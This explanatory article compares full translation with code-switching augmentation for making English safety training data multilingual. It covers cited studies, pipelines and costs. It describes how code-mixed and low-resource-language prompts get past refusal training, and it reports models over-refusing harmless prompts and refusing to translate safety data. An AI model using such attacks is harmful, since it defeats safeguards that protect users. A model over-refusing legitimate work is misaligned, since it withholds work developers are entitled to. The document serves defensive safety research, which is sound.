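# Code-switching augmentation versus full translation of safety training data

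## What are the two ways of making English safety data multilingual?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. They do this with safety training data, which pairs each prompt with the response the developer wants, either a refusal if the prompt is harmful or a helpful answer if it is not. Most of this data is in English, but the models converse in dozens of languages, and some will carry out a request in Swahili or Korean that they refuse in English.

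To try to close that gap, a developer can adapt the English examples in one of two ways. Full translation puts the whole prompt, and sometimes the response, into the target language, the one in which the developer wants the model to become safer. Code-switching augmentation translates only some words or phrases and leaves the rest in English. It is named after code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one sentence or conversation, which is everyday speech for many bilingual people. Some writers call this code-mixing. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text and speech, treats the two terms as synonyms, and any difference between them does not matter here.

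### What an item of safety data contains

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes an open training mix with about 208,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and about 201,000 harmless prompts paired with answers. The mix also includes 1.85 million rows of general instructions, which supplied 73.5% of the training signal. Some of the harmless prompts are short requests such as "write this" or "explain that". Without them, almost all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse based on phrasing alone.

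Developers usually feed such data to a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the given response. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the successive tokens (words or fragments of words) of the response. SFT adjusts the model to reduce

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

that is, to make each token of the wanted response more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum runs over the response only in the recipe of Neuwinger and colleagues. The model reads the prompt but gets no practice in producing it. This detail has a consequence for multilingual data: the language of the prompt affects when the model refuses, and the language of the response affects what it learns to write.

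Many developers follow SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the other y⁻. The loss is

− log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the other one. For a harmful prompt the refusal is y⁺ and an unsafe answer is y⁻. For a harmless prompt the helpful answer is y⁺ and a needless refusal is y⁻.

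Neuwinger and colleagues sampled these responses from their own fine-tuned model, several per prompt, and had a second model label them. This produced 58,272 pairs for the open Swiss model Apertus. Only 5,088 of them concerned harmful prompts, because each pair requires an unsafe answer and the model rarely gave one after SFT. Most of the errors left for DPO to correct were unwarranted refusals.

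Some safety data is used to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A developer can place one before or after a chat model. Each training example is a text with a label, and translation or word replacement changes only the text. Because a guard model doesn't have to write refusals, its results are only indirect evidence about a chat model.

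### Counting refusals and failures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, so lower is better. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines to answer. Both are needed to judge a model, because one that declined everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of harmful prompts but refused 32% to 45% of harmless ones. The over-refusal figure is probably somewhat too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

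In English, the refusal rate can often be approximated as the share of attacks that fail. This works less well in languages a model handles badly, where the reply may be off topic or unintelligible. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts in African languages, therefore counts such replies separately as deflections, and defines the refusal rate as the share of replies that are neither deflections nor successful attacks. The deflection rate was much higher on Amharic than on Hausa, a language with comparable resources, but the attack success rate was not. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which put 100 harmful prompts to four open models in English and Somali, likewise reports its result as a gap in explicit refusals and does not equate that gap with harmful compliance.

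Researchers call Somali a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and few tools such as translators and dictionaries. The term refers only to data, so a low-resource language can have many speakers. Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers, and Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo have tens of millions each. MultiJail, a widely used collection of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, classes English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Thai as medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource.

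### One prompt in three forms

Suppose the English data contains a question about getting through a neighbour's locked door. Developers call an original question like this a seed prompt because they make the other versions from it.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| English seed prompt | How can I open my neighbour's locked door without him noticing? |
| Full Spanish translation | ¿Cómo puedo abrir la puerta cerrada con llave de mi vecino sin que se dé cuenta? |
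| English with two Spanish words | How can I open my *vecino*'s locked *puerta* without him noticing? |

The last version replaces "neighbour" and "door" with their Spanish equivalents. Two of its eleven words have changed, so its mixing ratio (the share of replaced words) is about 18%. The rest is still English, including the possessive ending now attached to a Spanish noun. Training on the full translation exposes a model to a question with Spanish grammar, including the idiom *darse cuenta* for "notice", while training on the mixed version exposes it to two Spanish nouns in an English sentence.

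The response can change too. The English refusal might be "I can't help you get into someone else's home without their permission." A developer can keep it, translate it (*No puedo ayudarte a entrar en casa de otra persona sin su permiso*) or replace a word or two with Spanish, as in "someone else's *casa*". Three forms of the prompt and three of the response make nine combinations, including the original English pair.

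The ways of mixing languages in a training example are not equally useful. Pairing a Spanish prompt with an English refusal trains the model to decline Spanish requests, but in a language the user may not read. Pairing an English prompt with a Spanish refusal trains it to answer English speakers in the wrong language. A mixed-language response trains it to write mixed sentences, which few developers would want unless the user writes that way. In DPO, both responses in a pair should be in the same language. If the refusal is in Spanish and the unsafe answer is in English, the model can reduce the loss by favouring Spanish over English, without becoming any safer.

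The same choices apply to harmless items. For example, the seed prompt could be paired with a question about getting back into one's own house after losing the key, which the model should answer by suggesting a locksmith. If a developer translated only the harmful items, the model might learn to associate Spanish itself with refusal.

### How the gap arose and where it stands

Chat models learn many languages from the web text they are first trained on, but they learn to refuse later, from a much smaller body of data that is mostly English or Chinese. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. They also examined 24 highly ranked models whose makers had published a report. Twenty supported many languages, but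 only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe replies). Training against toxic or biased text in one language can work in others, but the studies the review cites found that refusal training transfers much less well.

A 2023 study translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and got GPT-4 to give unsafe answers with a 79% success rate, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). Soon afterwards, the paper that introduced MultiJail found that harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

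Those figures describe models that are now long out of date, and the gap now varies between models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models. The share of unsafe replies was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was 17.4 percentage points less safe in them, and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe. The gap has largely closed for the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lee and colleagues write that all of these stayed within one point either way, although their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

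Some open models still show large gaps in safety between English and other languages, and English is not always safer. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several with 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, answered none of the original English requests unsafely, but 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the requests in English and 5.3% in translation. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's safety in other languages from its English score or its size.

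*LSR* (2026) found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, whereas *TukaBench* found that switching from English to African languages did not consistently raise attack success. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two benchmarks use different prompts and measure different outcomes. A confused reply lowers the refusal rate without raising attack success, so part of the fall in *LSR* may reflect confusion rather than compliance.

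Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured replies to harmful and harmless prompts separately and found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones normally. A score computed from the models' internal activity still separated the two kinds of prompt. If this holds widely, a model may already represent the question about the neighbour's door as harmful when it arrives in Swahili, and lack only the link from that representation to a refusal. Either kind of training data would then be more likely to work than if the model could not process the request's meaning.

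### Training form and test form

Prompts that mix languages are a separate problem. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise a 2025 experiment they took part in. Attacks succeeded about 9% of the time with English prompts and about 69% with code-mixed paraphrases of them, rising above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. Such prompts may include English, where the model's refusals are strongest, but this evidently did not protect the model.

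So there are two goals, refusing prompts written wholly in another language and refusing prompts that mix languages, and either kind of training data could serve either goal. Code-switching augmentation in particular is not only a preparation for mixed prompts. As Mazumder and Anil describe, researchers have long used it on ordinary language tasks to improve a model in the other language itself, on the idea that foreign words in familiar English contexts help the model connect the two vocabularies. With Spanish as the target language, the possibilities are these:

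| Training data | Test prompt wholly in Spanish | Test prompt mixing English and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Fully translated | Does training on whole Spanish prompts lead the model to refuse new ones? | Does it still refuse when the two languages meet inside one sentence? |
| Mixed by replacing words | Are scattered Spanish words enough when the prompt contains no English at all? | Does artificial mixing prepare the model for mixing as people actually write it? |

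Each cell has to be tested separately, because a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. A model trained on the full translation can learn to refuse the lock question in Spanish without ever having seen Spanish and English in the same sentence. A model that refuses the version with *vecino* and *puerta* may be responding to "open", "locked" and "without him noticing", which are still in English and don't appear in the Spanish prompt. Training and test differ even in the bottom right cell, where they seem to match, because bilingual speakers don't switch languages by replacing every fifth word with its dictionary translation.

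To be complete, each cell also needs the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts in the same form and the same model's results without the extra data, since some models already refuse harmful prompts well in Spanish. No published experiment appears to fill all four cells for one chat model from a single set of seed prompts, so comparisons between the two rows have to rely on studies that use different models, languages and ways of judging replies.

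## How is each kind of data made?

Both methods start from the same English seed prompts and their responses. In full translation, most of the work is checking that each translated prompt keeps its meaning, is still harmful where it should be, and still fits its response. Code-switching augmentation can be done with just a short program and a dictionary, but some more careful versions take their foreign words from a finished translation, so the developer has to translate the data first.

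### Full translation, step by step

**Choosing the seeds.** A seed prompt should be harmful even without an attachment or an earlier conversation. Neuwinger and colleagues took the seeds for MSafeTemp, their multilingual safety dataset, from two public English collections. They used 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix for training and testing, and 200 from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for testing only. They left out HarmBench's copyright requests and those with a background passage, because the prompt alone doesn't define the harm in them. The translator's task differs between the two collections because the HarmBench seeds are single direct requests, while nearly all the WildGuardMix seeds are adversarial, meaning that they wrap the request in a role-play or a pretext that may run to a paragraph.

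The developer should also set aside the test seeds before translating anything. Otherwise the Spanish version of a request could end up in the training data and the Portuguese version in the test, and the score would partly measure memorization. Neuwinger and colleagues assigned 2,000 of the WildGuardMix seeds to training and 500 to testing, and kept every translation and paraphrase in the same set as its seed.

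**Translating.** The translator can be a conventional machine translation service or a large language model. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for Hindi, using Google Cloud Translation and the open model Llama-3.1-405B. Conventional services often work line by line and can damage computer code, web addresses and tables by translating parts that should stay as they are. The researchers therefore instructed Llama to leave such parts unchanged and to translate each prompt or response as a whole, which keeps its sentences connected.

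This method is called selective translation, but it is a form of full translation, not code-switching, because all the ordinary prose is translated into Hindi.

**Checking meaning and harm.** A translated prompt can be fluent but no longer harmful, for instance because the translator chose a milder word. If the developer then pairs that prompt with a refusal, the example trains the model to refuse a harmless request. Paul and colleagues had a second model grade each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and kept only those with full marks. A prompt that was no longer harmful would presumably get a lower grade for accuracy, but none of the five grades measures harm directly. Neuwinger and colleagues had the checking model assess harmfulness separately, which is safer for this kind of data.

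To pair a prompt with a response, the developer can translate the English response or have a model write a new one. Paul and colleagues translated the responses, including both members of each preference pair for DPO. Translation carries over whatever the English data treats as a proper refusal, along with any stock phrases. For MSafeTemp, a model wrote refusals of several lengths for the harmful prompts and answers for the harmless ones, and a model from another developer verified them. A newly written refusal can address the specific request, but the model that writes it must be both safe and competent in the target language.

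**Filtering.** Checking translations can remove a lot of data. Of 200,000 translated SFT examples, Paul and colleagues kept 100,000 of Llama's translations and 90,000 of Google's. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well on Hindi tasks as models trained on all the data, but the tasks tested mathematics, instruction-following and conversation, not refusal. Translation errors may matter more in safety data, where they can make the right response wrong.

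Their filter also had a second stage, in which the checking model graded how well each translated response answered its prompt. One criterion was helpfulness, and completely unhelpful responses got the lowest grade. A checking model that applied this criterion literally could mark down a correct refusal, so a developer who reuses such a filter on safety data should count how many refusals remain after filtering.

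### When the translator refuses

Many language models trained to refuse harmful content also decline to translate harmful questions, because the request contains the question and the translation would repeat it in another language. They decline even though a translated question gives nobody instructions. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the same problem when a developer asks such a model to paraphrase a harmful prompt or adapt it to another culture.

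The refusals slow the work down, and they may also make the translated set milder than the English one, because the most blatant requests are probably the most likely to trigger them. If the developer doesn't detect a refusal, its text goes into the dataset in place of the harmful prompt.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta and two universities, measured this problem in a related task. The researchers translated social media posts and comments from 17 languages into English so that English classifiers could label them as toxic or not. One of their translators was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model. They ran its output through a refusal detector and counted an output as a refusal if the detector gave a refusal probability above 0.95. After they trained the same model further on ordinary translation examples, its refusal rate fell in every language.

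Human annotators checked a sample of the outputs the detector had flagged in five of the languages. All the sampled outputs in Thai and German were real refusals, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were, so the detector's refusal rate was too high in some languages. The retrained model had translated every sampled post. The samples were small, in some cases perhaps only ten posts.

This is indirect evidence for safety data, since the texts were mostly posts rather than requests for dangerous help, and they were translated into English rather than from it. English classifiers did better on the retrained model's translations in 11 of the 17 languages, but the gains were mostly in well-resourced ones. The classifiers did worse in some low-resource languages, so a translator that no longer refuses may still translate poorly in the languages where developers most lack data.

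Paul and colleagues avoided the problem by using two translators. A guard model first labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Llama translated the safe items, and Google Cloud Translation translated the unsafe ones, about 5% of the data, because conventional services typically don't refuse to translate harmful text. It makes sense to set the guard model to flag too many items rather than too few, since Google can still translate a safe item flagged by mistake, but Llama may refuse to translate an unsafe item that the guard model missed.

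The unsafe items got Google's translations, which were probably weaker than Llama's. The checking model usually preferred Llama's version and rejected more of Google's, but it is also a Llama model and may have been biased towards Llama's translations. The difference was largest for code, tool use and instruction-following, so it may be smaller for harmful questions in plain prose.

In a dataset made up only of safety examples, this routing would also mean that nearly all the harmful prompts came from one translator and the harmless ones from the other. A model trained on them could learn to refuse based on the translator's style. Sending the harmless prompts through the conventional service as well would remove this difference in style, but would make their translations somewhat less fluent.

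### Translating around the harmful words

Neuwinger and colleagues made MSafeTemp by using a language model to translate prompts without showing it the harmful requests. Their method removes the words that make a prompt harmful, translates the rest, and then fills the gaps with words in the target language. The finished prompts are entirely in the target language, so this is also full translation.

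The invented example below shows the main stages for a prompt about opening a safe. The words in capitals are slots, each labelled with the type of thing that belongs there.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| English seed prompt | How can I open the safe without my boss noticing? |
| English frame | How can I open OBJECT without PERSON noticing? |
| Spanish frame | ¿Cómo puedo abrir OBJECT sin que PERSON se dé cuenta? |
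| Harmful version | ¿Cómo puedo abrir *la caja fuerte* sin que *mi jefe* se dé cuenta? |
| Harmless twin | ¿Cómo puedo abrir *la puerta* sin que *el bebé* se dé cuenta? |

The harmless version of the prompt is a question about how to open the door without the baby noticing. It is phrased like the harmful version, so a model trained on both cannot use phrasing alone to determine whether to refuse.

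A model called the extractor makes the frame. It looks for the smallest set of words that carries the harmful intent and replaces them with slots, each meant to hold one to three words. A second model, the judge, then checks that the frame is complete, that the slot labels are clear and that the rest of the text is unchanged. If the frame fails, the extractor tries again, at most twice. Prompts whose harm is spread over the whole text have no such words and are excluded.

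The translator leaves the slot labels in English and translates everything else. The judge compares the result with the original and marks any faulty passages, and a model repairs only those passages, for up to three rounds. Each frame also gets two paraphrases in the target language.

A model then fills the slots of each frame in five different ways. It chooses the words and writes the whole prompt anew around them, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that simply pasting words into the gaps produced ungrammatical prompts. In the Spanish frame above, for example, putting *los vecinos* (the neighbours) in the PERSON slot means that the verb outside the slot has to change from *se dé* to *se den*. Korean marks a noun's role with particles, Slavic languages change the noun's ending, and in Zulu the noun's class affects the prefixes of other words.

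At this stage the model writes a harmful prompt, so it may still refuse. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, the method reduces refusals because the model starts from an abstract frame rather than a complete harmful request.

In the last check, the judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, coherent, in the right language and faithful to the frame. An earlier version of the judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict, so the researchers now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion and use a program to combine the answers. The earlier version also checked grammar, but an audit of the German data showed that most of the errors it reported weren't errors, and some of its corrections introduced new ones. The researchers replaced the grammar check with grammatical requirements in the writing step.

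The harmless twins were much harder to make than the harmful versions. For WildGuardMix seeds, the final judge rejected only about 1% of the harmful versions but 48% of the proposed twins. For the direct requests from HarmBench, it rejected 39% of the twins, and about three quarters of the rejected twins were still unsafe. The rejection rate may be higher for WildGuardMix because an adversarial frame encourages a harmful answer whatever fills its slots.

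Neuwinger and colleagues sorted the accepted twins into two classes. Most are requests that a model can safely answer in full. The others have a legitimate purpose, but a complete answer would also reveal something dangerous. The researchers paired these with partial answers that help the user and leave out the dangerous detail. They excluded these requests when measuring over-refusal, since refusing them isn't clearly wrong.

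A separate part of the method adds local content. For almost every language, a model wrote a list of groups, organisations, events and other topics that matter locally, and a second model corrected it. The judge then decided whether anything on the list would make sense in a given frame, and something did for 28% of the WildGuardMix frames. Ordinary translation doesn't produce prompts with local content, because a Ukrainian translation of an American request still contains American references.

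Three frames with five fillings each give up to 15 harmful versions of a seed in each language. For 2,500 seeds and 44 languages, the maximum is 1.65 million versions, and the method produced about 94% of that. Including the twins and the localised prompts, the part of MSafeTemp made from WildGuardMix has 1.84 million rows. They all come from 2,500 English prompts, so there are far fewer different harmful ideas than rows. People who knew the languages and had experience in safety work rated a sample in 11 languages 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but a much smaller share of the "harmless" ones.

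### Swapping words with a dictionary

The simplest form of code-switching augmentation doesn't need a language model at all. A program takes an English prompt, a bilingual dictionary and a probability p, and treats each word as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is p or higher, keep the English word.
2. Otherwise look the word up in the dictionary. If it has no entry, keep the English word.
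3. If the entry lists several translations, pick one at random.
4. Put the translation in the place of the English word.

The program then attaches the original response, in English or in translation, to complete the example. This method doesn't need a model to process the prompt, so model refusals can't interrupt it.

The mixing ratio comes out lower than p, because some words have no entry. If c is the share of words that the dictionary covers, the expected mixing ratio is

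expected mixing ratio = p × c.

If the dictionary covers seven of the eleven words in the question about the neighbour's locked door, then with p = 0.3 the program replaces 2.1 words on average, a mixing ratio of about 19%. In about 8% of runs (0.7⁷), all seven words stay in English, so the developer needs to discard those unchanged copies. Even with a single translation per word, the seven replaceable words allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127 mixed versions of this one seed.

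A developer can also supply dictionaries for several languages and have the program pick one for each word. Few people would write the resulting mix of three or more languages, but a single set of examples exposes the model to all of them.

### Choosing words by alignment or by context

Random choice ignores the surrounding sentence. A dictionary translates "locked" with a basic form such as *cerrado*, so the program may turn "locked door" into *cerrado puerta*. A Spanish adjective normally follows its noun and agrees with it, as in *puerta cerrada*.

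Word alignment avoids this by taking the replacements from a full translation of the same sentence. An alignment program links each English word to its counterpart in the translation. Older programs learn the links from words that repeatedly occur together in large collections of translated sentences. Newer ones link the words whose numerical representations in a multilingual model are most similar. In the full Spanish translation of the lock question, "door" links to *puerta* and "locked" to *cerrada con llave*.

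The developer can then swap whole phrases, as long as no word inside the phrase links to a word outside it. "Locked door" can be swapped, which gives "How can I open my neighbour's *puerta cerrada con llave* without him noticing?" The longer phrase "neighbour's locked door" cannot. Its Spanish counterpart runs from *puerta* to *vecino* and includes *mi*, which links to the English "my" outside the phrase, so the swapped sentence would have two words for "my".

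Choice by context uses the rest of the sentence to pick the translation, the word to replace, or both. For example, the seed might be the harmless question about getting back into one's own house after losing the key. A Spanish dictionary offers *llave* for a door key, *clave* for the key to a code and *tecla* for a key on a keyboard. The developer can use a multilingual language model to score the sentence with each word and keep the most probable version. To decide where to switch, the developer can use a rule from linguistics that allows a switch only where both languages have the same word order. English and Spanish order "locked" and "door" differently, so under this rule either both words are translated or both stay in English.

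| Way of choosing | What the developer needs | What happens to "locked door" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | A dictionary | Either word may change alone, in its dictionary form |
| By alignment | A full translation and an alignment program | The phrase changes as a unit, with Spanish grammar |
| By context | A dictionary and a model that knows the target language | The model picks the form and the place that fit best |

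Alignment requires a full translation, which a developer could train on directly, so it loses much of the appeal of word swapping. It is mainly useful to developers who specifically want mixed-language examples. Having a model choose words by context requires no translated sentences, but the quality is limited by the model's knowledge of the target language, which is likely to be poor where data is scarce.

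### Harmful words and harmless frames

The choice of which words to translate matters for safety data because SFT can teach the model to refuse based on any part of a prompt that predicts the refusal. In the lock question, most of the evidence of bad intent is in "neighbour's", "locked" and "noticing". If these words stay in English, the model can refuse because of them and learn little from the Spanish words. If they are translated into Spanish, the remaining English gives less reason to refuse, so the model has to connect the refusal with the Spanish words.

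Random swapping rarely produces the second situation. With p = 0.3 and all three words in the dictionary, there is about a 3% chance (0.3³) that all three change and a 34% chance (0.7³) that none do. The real odds are probably worse for many harmful prompts, since general dictionaries tend to cover everyday words better than slang for drugs or weapons. A higher p helps, but it also replaces more of the frame, until the prompt becomes a word-for-word translation with English word order.

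A developer could instead pick the words deliberately. The slots that Neuwinger and colleagues extract mark the words that carry the harm, so the same step could guide word swapping, although they used it only for full translation. Applied to the question about the safe, it gives two kinds of mixed pair:

| What is in Spanish | Harmful prompt | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| The slots | How can I open the *caja fuerte* without my *jefe* noticing? | How can I open the *puerta* without the *bebé* noticing? |
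| The frame | *¿Cómo puedo abrir* the safe *sin que* my boss *se dé cuenta?* | *¿Cómo puedo abrir* the door *sin que* the baby *se dé cuenta?* |

In the upper pair, the English words are almost the same on both sides, so a model can tell the harmful prompt from its twin only by understanding the Spanish nouns. This probably prepares it better for prompts written wholly in Spanish. In the lower pair, the English nouns still show which prompt is harmful, so such examples can at most teach the model that the Spanish words around them don't change what it should refuse. But these examples resemble the way many bilingual people write, with English nouns inside a sentence in their own language.

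Code-switching, like full translation, requires changing the harmless items too. Each harmless twin needs Spanish words in the same places as its matching harmful prompt.

### Mixing by a language model

A language model can also do the mixing. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, used one to build CSRT, a set of harmful prompts for testing how models respond to mixed languages. CSRT is test data, but a developer could make training data the same way by starting from other seeds and adding responses.

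GPT-4o generated the code-switched prompts from the 315 prompts of MultiJail, which already existed in English and in human translations into nine other languages. For each prompt, it was given all ten versions and a definition of code-switching, and was asked to merge them into one. The merged prompts contain 7.8 languages on average. English supplies 20.9% of the tokens, and each of the other languages supplies between 7.5% and 10.4%. These prompts are far more mixed than the lock question with two Spanish nouns, and they combine more languages than almost any real user would.

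This route depends on full translation, since GPT-4o needed the complete prompt in every language before it could mix them. Yoo and colleagues also tried a version for developers who have only English prompts. In that version, a language model instead of human translators translates the prompt into the other languages, then writes the mixed version.

Once the translations exist, more mixtures are easy to produce. To study the effect of the number of languages, Yoo and colleagues took every possible selection of two, four, six, eight or ten of the ten languages. Applying these 511 selections to 315 prompts gives 160,965 mixed versions. The versions that combine English with one other language are closest to ordinary bilingual writing and would be the natural choice for a developer with a single target language.

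They also had harmless general-knowledge questions, available in ten languages, merged in the same way. They did this to test whether models understand mixed prompts, but a developer could use such questions as the harmless half of a training set. These questions would match the harmful prompts less closely than the twins in MSafeTemp do, because they differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm.

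A model that merges versions can switch languages at natural places and adjust the grammar, which a dictionary program cannot do. But the developer has less control, because an instruction to mix languages doesn't fix the mixing ratio or which words will change. The developer has to measure both afterwards. The model may also soften the request while rewriting it or refuse to write it, so the mixed prompts need the same checks for meaning, harm and refusals as a full translation.

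## What does each method cost, and which languages can it reach?

Translating a moderately sized safety dataset into 20 languages by machine costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Word swapping by machine costs less, but most of the saving disappears if the developer also wants responses in the target language. Having people check the data can cost far more than producing it with either method. Commercial translation systems cover nearly 200 languages, and word swapping could in principle reach others, although the published tests don't show this.

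### What drives the cost

Write N for the number of English examples, L for the number of target languages, s for the average length of an example in characters, a for the translator's price per character and v for the cost of checking one translation. Then

cost of full translation = N × L × (s × a + v).

Doubling the number of examples or languages doubles the total cost, while doubling the text length doubles the translator's bill and usually slows checking. Filtering also adds to the cost. Paul and colleagues kept only about half of their translated examples, and at that rate a developer would need to start with 20,000 English examples to end up with 10,000 in each language.

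With word swapping, the translator's bill gives way to a single payment d for each language's dictionary:

cost of word swapping = L × d + N × L × v.

Once the dictionary exists, making another mixed example takes only a moment of computing time, plus any checking. The exception is choosing words by alignment, which requires a full translation first.

Quality checks may be harder to automate for code-switched text. Mazumder and Anil report that existing automatic quality measures are unreliable on it, so developers have no trustworthy score for filtering out bad sentences. A bilingual reader would then have to do the filtering, which a model can do at least roughly for full translations.

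### A budget for 20 languages

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English prompt-response pairs, each with a 200-character prompt and an 800-character response. That is 10 million characters of English, so translating all of it into 20 languages means translating 200 million characters.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a standard rate of $20 per million characters, charged on the source text for each target language. At that rate, translating 10 million characters into 20 languages would cost $4,000, or $200 per language. Globalization Partners' *Best AI Translation Engines in 2026* (2026), a comparison by a translation company, lists $10 per million characters for Microsoft's service and $15 for Amazon's. The same job would cost $2,000 with Microsoft or $3,000 with Amazon.

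Providers of general-purpose language models charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. This estimate assumes that a token holds four characters of English, that the same text takes twice as many tokens in the average target language, and that each request includes 100 tokens of instructions. The total would then be 70 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model Google recommends for high-volume work such as translation, would do this for $271 at the prices Google published in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, one of the flagship models in OpenAI's *Pricing*, would cost $5,700. Both companies charge half as much for batch jobs, which suit this work because the results aren't needed immediately.

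| Job | Amount of text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by Google Cloud's standard service | 200 million characters | $4,000 |
| Translation by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 million tokens read, 100 million written | $271 ($136 in batch) |
| Translation by GPT-6 Astra | 70 million tokens read, 100 million written | $5,700 ($2,850 in batch) |
| One check of every pair by GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model | 200 million tokens read, 20 million written | $640 ($320 in batch) |

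The estimated cost of a check covers reading the English pair, its translation and 250 tokens of instructions, and writing a 100-token verdict. At these prices, checking a translation with the stronger model costs more than producing it with Flash-Lite.

All these costs grow with the length of the text. Many adversarial prompts are a paragraph long and many helpful answers fill a page, so a dataset averaging 4,000 characters per pair would cost about four times as much to translate. A model that reasons before it answers also costs more, because providers bill its reasoning tokens as output.

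Google Cloud charges by the number of English characters, so its standard service costs the same for Amharic as for French. A language model costs more for languages whose text its tokenizer splits into more tokens. If a language took five times as many tokens as English, the Flash-Lite bill would rise from about $14 to $32. This is still much less than Google Cloud's $200, so the larger risk with the cheaper model is that it translates badly or refuses the harmful prompts. A developer who has to send the refused prompts to a conventional service loses part of the saving.

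### What word swapping saves

A developer without dictionaries could make rough ones with the same translation service. Translating 20,000 English words of about eight characters each into 20 languages would cost $64 for 3.2 million characters. The service would translate each word without context, so the dictionaries would usually give one sense per word, and sometimes the wrong one.

The $64 covers only the prompts, while the $4,000 for full translation also covers the responses. If the developer leaves the responses in English, nothing else needs translating. If the model should learn to refuse or answer in the target language, the 800-character responses still need a full translation, which costs $3,200 at Google Cloud's standard rate. The total would then be $3,264, or 18% less than full translation.

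The developer could reduce this cost by translating a fixed set of 50 refusals once and reusing them. This wouldn't work for the harmless half of the data, because every helpful answer is different.

Having a language model mix languages within a prompt costs about as much as having it translate the prompt. Under the assumptions above, using Flash-Lite to replace 30% of the words in every prompt, with one mixed version per language, would cost about $42, while fully translating the same prompts would cost about $59. Translating each prompt first and then merging the translation with the English would cost about $107 in total. Yoo and colleagues used this two-step process in the version of their method that starts from English prompts alone.

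*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs no translated responses. It uses copies of the same model as teacher and student. The teacher gets a harmful prompt in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student gets only the prompt in the target language. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as the model would if it had also seen the English prompt.

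The developer then has to translate only the prompts, which lowers the Google Cloud bill in the example budget from $4,000 to $800. Extra training compute offsets part of that saving, because the model has to generate the responses and run as both teacher and student. The method also depends on the model already refusing the English prompts and being able to write the target language. If it writes Javanese poorly, for example, the student would learn from those flawed responses.

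### Training costs

The developer pays for the data once, but pays to train on it in every run. In the example, the English set contains 2.5 million tokens and the 20 translated copies contain 100 million. The increase is 40-fold rather than 20-fold because the example assumes that the target language takes twice as many tokens as English.

OpenAI lists $5 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $25 for the full GPT-4.1. One pass through the English data would cost $12.50 on the smaller model and $62.50 on the larger one. One pass through the translations would cost $500 or $2,500. These prices are useful only for comparison, since OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users.

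More safety data may also require more general data, so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. Neuwinger and colleagues combined their safety data with general instructions. If general data made up three quarters of the tokens, a set with 100 million safety tokens would contain 400 million in total, and one training pass on GPT-4.1 mini would cost $2,000.

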